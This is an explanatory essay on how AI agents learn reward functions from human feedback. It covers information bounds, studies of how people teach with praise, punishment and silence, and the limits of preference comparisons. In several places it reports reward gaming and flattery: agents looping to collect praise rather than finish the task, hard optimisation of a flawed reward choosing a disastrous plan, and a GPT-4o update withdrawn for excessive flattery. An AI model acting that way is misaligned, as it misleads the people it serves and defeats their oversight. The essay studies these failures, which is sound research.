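The wine buyer's message would fill a file of 290 kilobytes, about the size of a small photograph. Storing it is easy, but collecting it is hard because every bit has to be about someone's preferences. Specifying one of the 10^400 house plans in Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft game takes only about 1,330 bits, and the wine buyer's message is roughly 1,750 times as long. An owner who pressed one of two buttons every second, without a mistake or a break, would need 27 days to send it.

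Existing collections of votes are also small by this measure. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) analysed 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots and vote for the better one. Even if a win for either chatbot and a tie were all equally likely, these votes could convey at most 91,000 bits, or 4% of the 2.3 million.

Marklund and colleagues consider much larger figures. An outcome for their coding agent is a full history of prompts, data and logs, which they suggest might take terabytes to describe. Since any one history is very unlikely to be attainable, the designer would need to list perhaps millions or billions of them.

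But the theorem counts the bits needed to identify a safe outcome, which can be far fewer than the bits needed to describe it. If one history in a hundred is safe, identifying one takes 6.64 bits, no matter how long the history is. For the bracket in the formula to reach a terabyte at a threshold of 0.5, only about one history in 2 to the power of 16 trillion could be safe. A fraction that small is less absurd than it sounds, because nearly every random terabyte is gibberish. But an agent trained on human text and code has already learned that gibberish is worthless, so the designer doesn't have to supply that information.

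The assumption of independent rewards matters even more. It means that learning the reward of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. By contrast, the reward function with ten weights took only 66.4 bits to send, and rounding reduced the agent's reward by at most 1% of the possible total, however many outcomes there were. The message is short because the same ten features determine the reward everywhere. Real preferences surely have some structure of this kind, since someone who dislikes noise in the kitchen usually dislikes it in the hall.

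Marklund and colleagues recognise this and prove a second version of the theorem. They divide outcomes into groups, where outcomes in the same group have the same reward and rewards are independent between groups. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the attainability of a whole group. They argue that p would hardly change, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together.

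The result depends mostly on this last step. Suppose a group contains a million outcomes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. If they are all attainable together or not at all, the designer still needs 2.3 million bits. If their chances are independent, the agent can reach at least one of them 63% of the time, and the minimum falls to 3.7 bits. The real minimum is presumably somewhere between these and depends on how broad the groups are. For example, "the house is clean and the cat is calm" describes many outcomes that otherwise have little in common, and a capable agent could probably reach one of them in almost any house.

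The theorem also assumes that what the designer wants is unrelated to what the world makes possible. This is doubtful too, since people have long arranged the world to suit themselves. On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell mentioned work by Rohin Shah that infers people's preferences from this arrangement. For example, a robot that finds books shelved alphabetically can learn something about their owner's preferences before the owner sends any signal.

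The proof is sound, but the claim that virtually any such objective leads to catastrophe seems too strong. That claim holds only if preferences are much less regular than they appear, or if the regularities fail for the plans a powerful agent searches. The second possibility is more worrying, because the ten weights left out the cat, and an agent that searches widely for a high score is more likely than a weaker one to find the plan where the cat matters most. The bound is also only a minimum, so meeting it doesn't make a reward function safe.

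### Talking later, or doing less

Much of the wine buyer's difficulty comes from having to write the instructions before knowing which shop the agent will visit. If the agent can phone from the shop, the instructions only have to cover that shop's stock. The minimum information needed for an even chance of a drinkable bottle drops from 2.3 million bits to 2.33 bits, and 6.64 bits are enough to guarantee one. Marklund and colleagues suggest something similar when they recommend updating the reward function while the agent works. The designer can comment on the agent's actions, and the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of. However, every new shop requires another call, and the person answering must be able to judge a wine from the agent's description.

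They also prove that a weaker agent can benefit from a very short message. Suppose the agent doesn't simply take the plan with the highest score. It starts from a set of plans that look equally good before anyone knows how the world works, and chooses each with a probability proportional to

exp(λ × score under r̂)

This is the noisy-choice formula again, with λ in place of β. At λ = 0 the agent ignores its reward function, and as λ grows it optimises harder. The theorem states that however few bits the message contains, some reward function and some λ above zero let the agent do better than it would without a message. The only condition is that some starting plans may turn out better than others.

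For example, suppose a reward function scores 1,001 plans. Five hundred are good, with a true value of 0.6 and a score of 1. Five hundred are mediocre, with a true value of 0.4 and a score of 0. The last is a disaster with a true value of 0, but the reward function gives it a score of 5.

| λ | Chance of the disaster | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.9% | 0.52 |
| 1 | 7% | 0.51 |
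| 2 | 84% | 0.09 |
| 3 | nearly 100% | 0.002 |

Optimizing a flawed reward function lightly does some good, but optimizing the same function heavily is disastrous. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' law. Developers already optimize lightly when they keep a chatbot close to its original model during training or stop training early.

The proof guarantees only that a good value of λ exists. In the example, the best possible gain is about 0.02, and a designer who overshot from 0.5 to 2 would lose twenty times as much. The theorem doesn't help the designer find the right λ without knowing about the disaster. Holding the agent back also gives up most of what a stronger agent could achieve with a better reward function.

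### Judging and reporting

*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) divides giving feedback into two stages. A person first forms a judgement from their values, then expresses it as a signal. Each stage can pass on only a limited amount of information, so the signal can't convey more about the person's values than the stage with the lower limit allows.

Suppose the agent has to tell apart 1,024 equally likely sets of values, which takes 10 bits, and that any wrong answer is a complete failure. If the person's judgement captures 3 bits, Fano's inequality gives a failure rate of at least

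1 − (3 + 1)/10 = 60%

A rating scale that could carry 6 bits, or even 60, would leave this figure the same. To change it, the designer would have to make judging easier, perhaps by giving the person more time or a clearer summary of what they are rating.

Cao concludes that more labels alone can't lower this floor, which is true in his model because every label concerns a new case with its own target, leaving the agent only one signal to decode each target. The conclusion doesn't follow for a person whose preferences stay the same, because repeated signals can make up for a narrow channel as long as each adds new information. In the assistive bandit, each suggestion adds to what the earlier ones revealed, and the seven answers that narrowed θ to 1/128 each conveyed only one bit. Cao also warns that once an agent has learned all that the channel can convey about people's values, further training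 may teach it the channel's quirks, such as raters' fondness for flattery.

In Xing's model, the amount of information that gets through the judging stage can drop quickly. People choose between two options by the noisy-choice model, but β now measures how closely they attend to that particular comparison. At β = 0, each press is equally likely to pick either option, so it conveys nothing about what they want.

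For small differences, the information in a choice grows with the square of β, so halving the person's attention, and with it β, leaves a quarter of the information. Suppose the two rewards differ by 1 and the agent may be wrong about which is better at most 5% of the time. Xing's lower bound on the number of choices needed is 4 when β is 1 and 325 when β is 0.1. A hurried person can therefore tell the agent less with many button presses than a careful person does with a few.

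Xing examined an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. On average, each answer carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer. The most sensitive participant's β was six times the least sensitive one's, so on the hardest comparisons the most sensitive participant's answers carried up to 36 times as much information. People may well differ less, or more, when they judge chatbots or cleaning robots. At 0.33 bits per answer, the 2.3-million-bit message would take about seven million answers.

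### What it costs to know what one wants

Answering carelessly can be sensible if the question isn't worth the effort. Xing's model is motivated by an economic theory called rational inattention, in which a person weighs the benefit of a better choice against the effort of examining the options. The more effort each bit of information takes, the lower the person's β.

Hadfield-Menell made a broader version of this point on AXRP. People often have to work out what they want, what kind of person they want to be and what kind of world they want to live in. He said this takes time and can be painful, and called it one of the "unavoidable costs to normative information", meaning information about how to value outcomes. He concluded that the best pair of strategies in an assistance game may leave the agent partly ignorant of the person's reward function, even when the person could disclose it fully.

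In the paperclip game, one yes-or-no answer added 17.5 to the agent's expected reward, while a third signal for people whose θ is between 4/9 and 5/9 added only another 0.28. If someone would give up 1 to avoid working out whether their θ is 0.43 or 0.46, the third signal takes more effort than it justifies. The two players share a reward, so that effort lowers the agent's reward too, and the agent has no reason to ask for more detail.

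Signals are worth more when the stakes are higher. If the agent will make a thousand batches, the third signal is worth 278, which easily justifies a little self-examination. A more powerful agent raises the stakes further, but it doesn't help the person decide what they want any faster. The agent can learn how the world works from ever more data, but everything it learns about what to value has to come, directly or indirectly, from people. Hadfield-Menell thinks this imbalance explains much of the concern about existential risk from AI. He suggested that the less an agent knows about people's goals, the more it should limit some of what it does, such as how quickly it changes the world.

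## What do people mean by reward, punishment and silence, and can an agent learn it?

If an agent can learn what to value only from people, it matters what they mean by pressing a button. Many early systems treated a positive press as a reward and a negative press as a penalty, and the agent tried to maximize the total over time. Experiments with ordinary teachers suggest that people usually mean something else by both buttons, and that they often mean something by pressing neither.

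### Rewards for things that haven't happened yet

Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, found that people use a reward signal to steer what a robot does next as well as to judge what it has done. Eighteen people taught a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake in a kitchen with about 10,000 possible states. They could communicate with Sophie only by dragging the mouse up for a positive message or down for a negative one, and clicking on an object to show what the message was about. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal describe the experiment in more detail in a companion paper with the same main title.

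The researchers told participants that the messages were feedback, but many also used them to tell Sophie, the robot, what to do next. Feedback about an object should concern the one Sophie had just used, yet for 8 of the 18 participants, fewer than half of the messages about objects did. Even clearer evidence is that fifteen participants rewarded an empty bowl or tray on the shelf in front of the robot. No correct sequence of steps leads to that situation, so such a reward can only mean something like "pick this up".

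The learning algorithm could not use this advice. It ignored the choice of object and treated every message as a reward or punishment for the state of the kitchen, so someone who rewarded the bowl to get Sophie to pick it up was actually rewarding Sophie for facing the shelf. Many participants noticed that the object messages "didn't seem to work" and stopped sending them. Thomaz and Breazeal then modified the robot to accept guidance, and its learning improved significantly on several measures in a second study.

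People also praised more than they punished. On average, 69.8% of rewards were positive, and most participants already gave more positive than negative rewards in the first quarter of training, well before the robot was acting correctly. They may have wanted to encourage it, and may also have given up on punishment because it didn't visibly react. The number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training, apparently because people came to believe that their messages were helping. So the amount of praise depended partly on what people thought of the learner, and an agent that treats it as a measure of performance will be misled. Even so, 17 of the 18 participants successfully taught the robot the kitchen task.

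### How an agent that adds up praise goes round in circles

It can be fatal when the agent finds a way to earn the same praise repeatedly. Suppose the cleaning robot is three steps from its charging dock. Its owner gives +1 for each step towards the dock and −0.5 for each step away, and the lesson ends when the robot docks. With a discount factor of 0.9, going straight there earns

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71

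The robot can do better by taking two steps forward, then one back, one forward, one back, and so on forever:

1 + 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.729 − … ≈ 3.61

Each step back brings a penalty of 0.5 but lets the owner praise the next step forward again, so the robot never charges. To prevent this, the owner would have to punish each backward step by more than 0.71. With a discount factor of 0.99, the punishment would have to exceed 0.97, almost the full value of the praise. The owner could instead reward only the final step, but then the robot would get no help until it found the dock by chance. A robot that took each +1 to mean "that was the right step" would learn the route from three presses.

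In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues used loops like this to find out what people intend by their feedback. If people expect a learner to maximise reward, they should avoid creating loops, or remove them once the learner starts to exploit them. If people are instead signalling which actions are right, they have no reason to do either.

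Participants were asked to teach a virtual dog to reach a house by following a path around a garden. In the first experiment, 39 online participants responded to single steps by 24 different dogs, using a scale that ran from a mild shock through scolding, nothing and praise to a few treats. The feedback from 36 participants created at least one loop of steps that a reward-seeking dog would exploit. The result did not depend on how the researchers converted shocks and treats into numbers, because participants had also judged which combinations a dog would accept.

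Because a new dog took each step, participants may not have thought about loops. Ho and colleagues therefore had 37 people teach a single dog, programmed to improve regardless of their feedback. When it walked a six-step loop on the last day, it still earned 0.67 on average, on a scale where praise was worth 0.5 and treats 1. In a longer version, with seven days of perfect behaviour before the loop, the average fell to 0.19, which was not significantly different from zero. People gradually cut back on praise once a learner has mastered the task.

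In the most convincing experiment, Ho and colleagues assigned each of 180 people to train one of six algorithms that responded to their feedback. Four algorithms added up rewards, and two treated feedback as evidence about the behaviour the teacher wanted. People taught all six to stay on the path, but only the two that treated feedback as evidence consistently went into the house. The others tended to stay outside collecting praise. All six could learn the full task from a simulated teacher that mainly rewarded arrival. Participants didn't reduce their rewards when a learner exploited them, and they gave slightly larger rewards to the learners that planned ahead, which were the best at exploiting them. The results were similar when the learners made no random moves and when they looked like children instead of dogs.

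This is strong evidence that people use rewards as messages, at least in a game where shocks and biscuits are pictures. Similarly, Sarin, Ho and colleagues found in *Punishment* that people expect a punishment that sends a message without imposing a loss on the recipient to be as effective as one that imposes a loss.

The meaning of the messages is less clear. In the first dog experiment, 15 participants rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded almost any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, perhaps because they wanted to teach "stay on the path" before teaching the whole route. An agent that takes a reward to mean "that was the best step" will misunderstand the second group.

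### Predicting the trainer

TAMER, an algorithm for learning from a human trainer, avoids loops by not adding up future rewards. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, argue that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects before judging it. The agent therefore only has to predict the judgement. At each step, it does the following:

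1. For each available action a in the current state s, predict the trainer's response, Ĥ(s, a).
2. Take the action with the highest prediction.
3. If the trainer responds, compare the response with the prediction and adjust the model.
4. If the trainer does nothing, leave the model unchanged.

Next to the dock, a trained TAMER robot predicts feedback of +1 for going forward and −0.5 for going back, so it goes forward. The predictions don't have to be the right size as long as they rank the actions correctly. The robot doesn't need to try random actions, because punishment lowers the prediction for a bad action until another action has a higher one.

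Knox and Stone (2008) tested TAMER on the video game Tetris. With human trainers, the agent cleared an average of more than 50 lines by its third game, and it learned about ten times faster than the best programs without a trainer. But TAMER relies on the trainer to distinguish good steps from bad ones. If an owner praises every step on the path, as 16 of the dog trainers did, it predicts the same thing for forward and back, and the robot may still wander.

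Knox and Stone also suspected that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, showed that a trainer's response to an action does depend on how the learner currently behaves. Their algorithm, COACH, treats feedback as an estimate of the action's advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a and then behaves as usual, and V is the total if it behaves as usual from the start. Take the owner with θ = 0.8, who gets 0.8 from a slow run and 0.2 from a fast one, and add a medium run worth 0.5. If each run is a separate decision, the advantages are:

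| Robot's usual behaviour | Average reward | Slow run | Medium run | Fast run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast 90% of the time, otherwise slow | 0.26 | +0.54 | +0.24 | −0.06 |
| Slow 90% of the time, otherwise fast | 0.74 | +0.06 | −0.24 | −0.54 |

The owner praises a medium run early in training and punishes the same run later. Averaging the two responses makes the owner seem indifferent to medium runs. COACH uses each response to make the action slightly more or less likely, not as a permanent rating of it, so the change in standards does no harm. MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to teach a physical robot several behaviours.

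COACH may also explain why praise fades, since the advantage of a slow run falls from +0.54 at first to +0.06 once it is routine. But it doesn't fully fit the dog experiments. An action the learner always takes has an advantage of zero, yet after seven perfect days people still gave correct steps a reward of about 0.4. People seem to praise both improvement and correctness.

A third approach is to keep a list of tasks the person might have in mind and use each response to narrow it down. The robot in Wang, Trimbach and colleagues (2020), *Teaching a Robot Tasks of Arbitrary Complexity via Human Feedback*, picks an action that would be correct for about half of the remaining tasks. It then gives a "strike" to every task inconsistent with the trainer's response, and chooses the task with the fewest strikes. This is successive halving with some tolerance for mistaken presses. In tests by Wang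 and colleagues, the method did better than TAMER and COACH, especially when feedback contained mistakes, and more than half of the participants successfully taught all the tasks. The comparison slightly favors the method, because the robot began with a list of basic tasks and rules for combining them. Trainers also had to respond to every action, which people often don't do unprompted.

### What silence tells the agent

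A dog trainer who does nothing may mean "try something else" or "keep going". Peng, Loftin and colleagues give this example in *Language and Policy Learning from Human-delivered Feedback* to show why an agent needs to know the trainer's habits. TAMER ignores silence because the trainer may be distracted, or may have left once the robot was good enough. This is safe, but it wastes information if the trainer is paying attention.

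Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, model the trainer with three numbers. The trainer misjudges an action with probability ε. They stay silent with probability μ⁺ if they think the action was correct, and with probability μ⁻ if they think it was wrong. Otherwise they reward or punish it. The probability of silence is then

P(silence | correct) = (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻

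P(silence | wrong) = εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻

In the main experiments, a virtual dog has to chase away rats that come from different sides of the screen. When a rat appears, the dog can run to any of four edges. An untrained dog gives each edge a 0.25 probability of being the right one. Suppose it runs left and the trainer does nothing.

Let ε be 0.05, and suppose the trainer mostly gives rewards, staying silent after 10% of the actions they think are correct and 90% of those they think are wrong. Silence then has a probability of 0.14 if left was correct and 0.86 if it was wrong. Bayes' rule gives

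- left was correct: 0.25 × 0.14 = 0.035, which becomes 0.035 / 0.68 ≈ 0.05
- left was wrong: 0.75 × 0.86 = 0.645, which becomes 0.645 / 0.68 ≈ 0.95

With other trainers, the same silence means something different:

| Trainer's habit | Belief that left was correct after a reward | After a punishment | After silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly rewards | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Mostly punishes | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
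| Usually does both | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.25 |

Reward and punishment mean the same thing in every row, because the trainer's willingness to respond cancels out, but the meaning of silence changes. If the trainer usually rewards correct actions and punishes wrong ones, the agent learns nothing from silence, because it is equally likely after either.

The agent also has to allow for trainers who aren't watching. If the trainer who mostly gives rewards looks away half the time, silence lowers the agent's belief to 0.17 instead of 0.05.

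Loftin and colleagues found that volunteers mostly gave rewards in 125 of 227 training sessions, usually gave both rewards and punishments in 93, and mostly punished in only 6. But many of the volunteers came from dog-training groups, where trainers often reward good behaviour and ignore the rest. Among paid online workers teaching the same dog, 85% of sessions used both rewards and punishments. So the value of interpreting silence depends a lot on who is teaching.

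An agent can learn the trainer's habit during training. Suppose earlier rewards have convinced the dog that it should run left for a certain rat. If it runs right twice by mistake and the trainer is silent both times, the odds that this trainer mostly rewards rather than mostly punishes rise by a factor of (0.86/0.14)², or about 38. The dog can then use silence to learn about rats it has had no explicit feedback on. Loftin and colleagues built this inference into an algorithm called I-SABL. A simpler algorithm, SABL, needs someone to specify the trainer's habit in advance.

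They compared the two with simulated trainers in a grid world where the agent had to identify one of 192 possible tasks. The table shows the average number of steps this took:

| How the agent treats silence | Trainer mostly rewards | Trainer mostly punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Knows what it means | 65 | 51 |
| Infers what it means | 69 | 76 |
| Ignores it | 153 | 191 |
| Assumes the opposite meaning | Usually failed | Usually failed |

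When the trainer mostly gave rewards, an agent that inferred the trainer's habit did nearly as well as one that knew it. When the trainer mostly punished, the inferring agent needed only about 15 explicit responses, because the trainer had little to punish when the agent made few mistakes, and the agent kept learning from the silence. The last row is a milder case of the swapped code. The agent understood rewards and punishments correctly but failed because it misread silence.

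The advantage also appeared with people. In the first volunteer study, SABL learned the whole behaviour in 53% of sessions even though it ignored silence, compared with 17% and 19% for two algorithms that treated feedback as numbers to average. In the second study, I-SABL succeeded in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%. SABL did worse than in the first study, probably because more people in the second group gave mostly rewards, which left it with less to learn from.

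One weakness of I-SABL is that it assumes a trainer's way of giving feedback stays fixed. In the first study, about 7% of sessions began with mostly rewards and ended with both rewards and punishments. Once the dog was doing well, one participant began rewarding correct moves only occasionally, so silence gradually stopped being a sign of failure.

The grid-world test also comes closest to sending a reward function. The agent treats an action as correct if it is optimal for the task the trainer has in mind, so every response from the trainer is evidence about that task. This lets the agent act well even where it has had no feedback. Peng and colleagues combined this approach with spoken-style commands such as "move the blue chair to the purple room". Thirty online workers trained a virtual dog by reward and punishment, and it learned the right behaviour in 90% of the tasks.

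### Accepted suggestions, rephrased requests and thumbs

These algorithms were designed for one trainer watching one learner. Today's commercial systems have far more users, most of whom are trying to get something done rather than teach the system. Developers have to interpret whatever signals they leave.

The AI code editor Cursor has an autocomplete feature that learns from whether programmers accept its suggestions. As its developers explained in September 2025, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a programmer will accept with probability p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

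0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model should therefore make a suggestion only if it has more than a 25% chance of being accepted. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. This old idea of treating feedback as reward works reasonably well here because each suggestion is nearly a separate decision. Ho and colleagues point out that the two interpretations of feedback can't be told apart when the task is a single choice, so there is no loop for the model to exploit.

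Conversations contain richer signals. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, by Zizhao Chen, Yoav Artzi and colleagues (2025), builds on the fact that people tend to rephrase a request, get annoyed or give up when a model misunderstands them. Their model reviewed its past conversations, judged its actions by people's reactions, and trained on the results. Over thousands of interactions in a game about identifying abstract shapes, its success rate rose from 31% to 82% without any labels from annotators. The model had already learned from ordinary language what replies like "no, the other one" mean, so it could use them as feedback.

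Understanding a signal correctly is not always enough. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become excessively flattering. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and later concluded that this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The thumbs-up ratings probably did express approval, but people approve of some responses that don't serve them well.

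### When nobody says which signal means yes

So far, every agent has known which signals express approval. Now suppose the cleaning robot has two unlabeled buttons, one round and one square. The owner presses round after slow runs and square after fast ones. The owner may like quiet and use round to mean "good", or like speed and use round to mean "bad". Both explanations predict the same presses.

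This is the symmetry problem. Write c for a code and c̄ for the same code with its meanings swapped. If owners make mistakes equally often with either button, then

P(presses | θ, c) = P(presses | 1 − θ, c̄)

More data can't help, because it changes both sides equally. If 30% of owners like quiet and the robot has no idea what the buttons mean, it will still put the probability that this owner likes quiet at 0.30 after a thousand presses. Suppose it knows that 90% of people use the round button for approval. The presses can then raise the probability to

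0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.79

but no further. Something other than the presses has to break the tie.

The simplest way to learn what a signal means is to see which one the owner gives after an event that every owner would judge the same way. If the robot knocks over a vase and the owner presses square, square almost certainly means "bad". Designers often do something like this in a calibration session, where they know what the person means by each signal. Researchers have also tried to do without calibration by making other assumptions.

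### Knowing which tasks are possible

In *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions* (2014), Jonathan Grizou and colleagues replace the labels with a list of possible tasks. Their main application is a brain–computer interface, which reads electrical activity from a person's scalp and normally needs calibration for each user. For each possible task, the algorithm assumes that task is the correct one, labels every signal "right" or "wrong" accordingly, and checks whether the labels divide the signals into two consistent groups.

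Suppose a robot is in a corridor with five tiles, and a person wants it to reach one of them. After each move, the robot gets a reading between 0 and 10 but doesn't know whether high or low is good.

| Move | Reading | If the goal is tile 2 | If the goal is tile 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From tile 1 to tile 2 | 8 | right | right |
| From tile 3 to tile 2 | 7 | right | wrong |
| From tile 2 to tile 3 | 2 | wrong | right |
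| From tile 4 to tile 5 | 3 | wrong | right |

If the goal is tile 2, the right moves have high readings and the wrong ones have low readings. If the goal is tile 5, the high and low readings are mixed together among the right and wrong moves. The other three tiles don't fit either, so the robot can infer both the goal and what the readings mean. Swapping the meanings wouldn't explain the readings as well, because no goal makes it right to move away from tile 2 in both directions.

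The tie returns if the only possible goals are the two ends of the corridor. Every move towards one end is a move away from the other, so both goals fit the data equally well, with opposite meanings for the signals. The robot can break the tie by standing still in the middle. Standing still is wrong whichever end the person wants, so whatever signal the robot gets for it must mean "wrong".

Grizou and colleagues tested an algorithm that could work out the task and the meaning of the signals together, without a calibration session. They used both artificial signals and real brain recordings. To learn efficiently, the algorithm had to choose moves that would reduce its uncertainty about both the task and the signals. The method depends on the person and the machine agreeing about which tasks are possible and what kinds of meaning a signal can have, which is a strong assumption for a household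 robot.

### Assuming that good results are rare

Interaction-grounded learning (IGL) relies on the assumption that an agent acting at random will seldom do what the person likes, rather than on a list of tasks. AIhub's *Learning personalized reward functions with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (2023) explains the idea with a newly adopted dog called Lassie. Her owner offers her various things and watches how she reacts. If she barks at almost everything, barking probably isn't a sign of delight. The agent learns a decoder that treats the rare reaction as a reward, and at the same time learns which actions produce it. This works only if her reactions depend consistently on what she likes.

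Suppose the cleaning robot tries ten routes, and the owner presses round after one of them and square after the other nine. The owner likes either one of the routes or nine of them. IGL rules out nine by assumption, so round must mean "good". The assumption doesn't help when there are only two routes and the owner likes one of them, because both signals are then equally common.

Assuming that a rare signal means praise can also be badly wrong. If nine routes are fine and the tenth frightens the cat, the rare press is a complaint, but the robot will take it for praise and choose that route every time. The same mistake would happen with Lassie if a neighbour's lawnmower made her shake with fear, since shaking is rare too.

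Jessica Maghakian, Akanksha Saran and their colleagues developed a version called IGL-P to fix this. It allows for three states (good, neutral and bad), using rarity to separate good and bad from neutral, and some labelled examples to tell good from bad. IGL-P also learns which signals are rare for each kind of user, which is useful because the same signal can have opposite meanings. A wagging tail, for example, can mean that a dog is happy but that a cat is angry.

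IGL-P was tested on two kinds of recommendation. For images shown to Windows users, it got as much desirable feedback as Microsoft's existing system and less negative feedback, although specialists had refined the existing system's reward function over years. The other test used data on emoji reactions from readers of different Facebook news pages. Earlier versions of Facebook's formula had given some groups of readers better recommendations than others, while IGL-P served all of them consistently well. These are good results on realistic problems, but users in these settings ignore most of what appears on the screen. The assumption that good outcomes are rare is therefore much more plausible there than it would be for a competent assistant. As the assistant improves, approval should become common, and a decoder that still treated rare signals as approval could start to favor responses that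 draw complaints.

### Letting the person adapt

In *First Contact* (2022), Reddy, Levine and Dragan study interfaces that turn a person's raw signals, such as hand gestures or eye movements, into the movements of a cursor or robot. Their method requires neither a list of tasks nor an assumption about rarity. They reason that people give less noisy commands when an interface is intuitive. Their algorithm therefore looks for the interface with the highest mutual information between the person's commands and the changes that follow, without ever learning what the person was trying to do.

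To test whether this score tracks actual success, they analysed 540,000 examples of people using different interfaces to type, play games and control simulated robots. The average rank correlation between score and success was 0.43, which is useful but far from reliable. They then trained interfaces from scratch. Twelve people controlled a cursor with a mouse whose movements the researchers had distorted, and one expert user made hand gestures at a webcam to land a spacecraft in a game. Learning a usable interface took less than half an hour.

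Mutual information alone can't solve the symmetry problem, because swapping left and right throughout leaves it unchanged, so the person's reaction has to settle which mapping is right. If a reversed cursor confuses them, their commands become erratic and the score falls. If they get used to it, the score stays high, but the reversal no longer matters because they are getting the cursor where they want it. Both outcomes require the person to see immediately what each command does. An owner who presses a button and leaves for work doesn't see this, and may not discover for weeks that the robot has learned the opposite of what the button means.

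## What can a comparison between two options not express?

An owner with two unlabelled buttons can't be sure which one the robot interprets as approval. Chatbot developers avoid most of this problem by showing a person two responses and asking which is better, a question that both sides already understand. Such comparisons are the most common signal in language-model training, and they suit tasks with no right answer to check, such as judging which of two poems is better, an example from the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*. But each choice conveys at most one bit and doesn't show how much better the chosen response is.

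### From choices to rewards

Ordinal feedback says only which option is better, while cardinal feedback also says by how much. Training needs numbers, so developers usually convert choices into rewards with the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It is the noisy-choice formula with two options:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B)))

In RLHF, developers look for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable, then train the chatbot to earn high rewards. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model.

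If an owner values a slow run at 0.8, a medium run at 0.5 and a fast run at 0.2, and never makes a mistake, their choices reveal only the order slow, medium, fast. The choices would be the same if the medium run were worth 0.79 or 0.21, or with any other rewards in that order. The order is enough if the robot can simply pick one of the three. It is not enough if the robot's quiet mode has become unreliable and half of attempted slow runs turn into fast ones. An attempt is then worth 0.5 on average, so the robot should choose a medium run if that is worth 0.79, but attempt a slow run if the medium run is worth 0.21.

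An owner whose choices are sometimes inconsistent gives the robot more information. With β = 5, they choose slow over medium 51% of the time if medium is worth 0.79, 82% if it is worth 0.5, and 95% if it is worth 0.21. The robot can therefore estimate the gap between the two rewards by repeating the question. It can't detect a constant added to all three rewards, but such a constant wouldn't change any decision.

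This works only if people's choices vary in the way the model assumes. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare correcting an obvious spelling mistake with correcting dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would choose the corrected version in both cases, so under the model the two improvements would count as about equally important. Even if the model were exactly right, large gaps would be hard to measure. With β = 5, people choose the worse option about once in 150 times when the gap is 1, and once in 22,000 times when it is 2. Real datasets usually compare each pair only once. A reward model can pool similar pairs, but the pooled frequencies then mix one person's inconsistency with disagreement between people.

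Some patterns of choice don't fit any set of rewards. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each two-thirds of the time, the Bradley-Terry model fits best when all three have the same reward. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites studies that found such cycles in human preferences.

### Same answers, different priorities

Whitfill and Slocum prove that even perfectly consistent comparisons can leave the best model undetermined. Suppose a developer has two versions of a chatbot that differ on only two prompts. Version 1 gives the better answer about a drug dose, and version 2 writes the better birthday poem. Ana and Ben agree on both points, but they weigh the prompts differently:

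| | Value of the better dose answer | Value of the better poem | Preferred version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 1 | Version 1, by 9 |
| Ben | 1 | 3 | Version 2, by 2 |

Ana and Ben give identical answers when asked about each prompt separately, however often the developer asks. A training method that receives only these answers has to produce the same result for both. Version 1 would be the wrong choice for Ben and version 2 the wrong choice for Ana, so no such method can find the best available model for every possible person.

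The problem doesn't arise if one version is better on every prompt, but training often makes a model better on some prompts and worse on others. When Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 test examples through a DPO run, the overall error fell, but the error on 27% of the examples rose.

The proof also assumes that people answer consistently. If Ana's and Ben's answers varied according to the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, Ana would choose the better poem 73% of the time and Ben 95%, so repeating the question would tell them apart.

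The developer could also tell Ana and Ben apart without relying on noise, by asking, "Would you rather have the better dose answer or the better poem?" This is still a choice between two options, but they answer it differently. The question about one slow run or three fast ones revealed the robot owner's θ in the same way. So ordinary preference data is limited by keeping each comparison within one prompt. Comparing whole models would settle every trade-off at once, but Whitfill and Slocum suggest that a labeller might need weeks to decide between two chatbots.

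### Putting a price on an improvement

Their own remedy is to ask labellers how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. If w is the stated price for moving from response y to response y′ on prompt x, the reward function should minimise the sum of

(r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w)²

over all the judgements. Ana's prices of 10 and 1 then lead to version 1, and Ben's prices of 1 and 3 lead to version 2. Whitfill and Slocum prove that with enough judgements this method always finds the person's favourite available model, provided that each extra dollar is worth the same to that person.

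Five labellers priced more than 25,000 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena and from conversations released by the AI company Anthropic. They said pricing a pair took roughly 6–10% longer than just choosing the better response. In one pair with a high price (6.34), the worse response to a question about data structures was just a spreadsheet error message. In a pair with a low price (0.13), both responses accurately explained the term "nuclear family".

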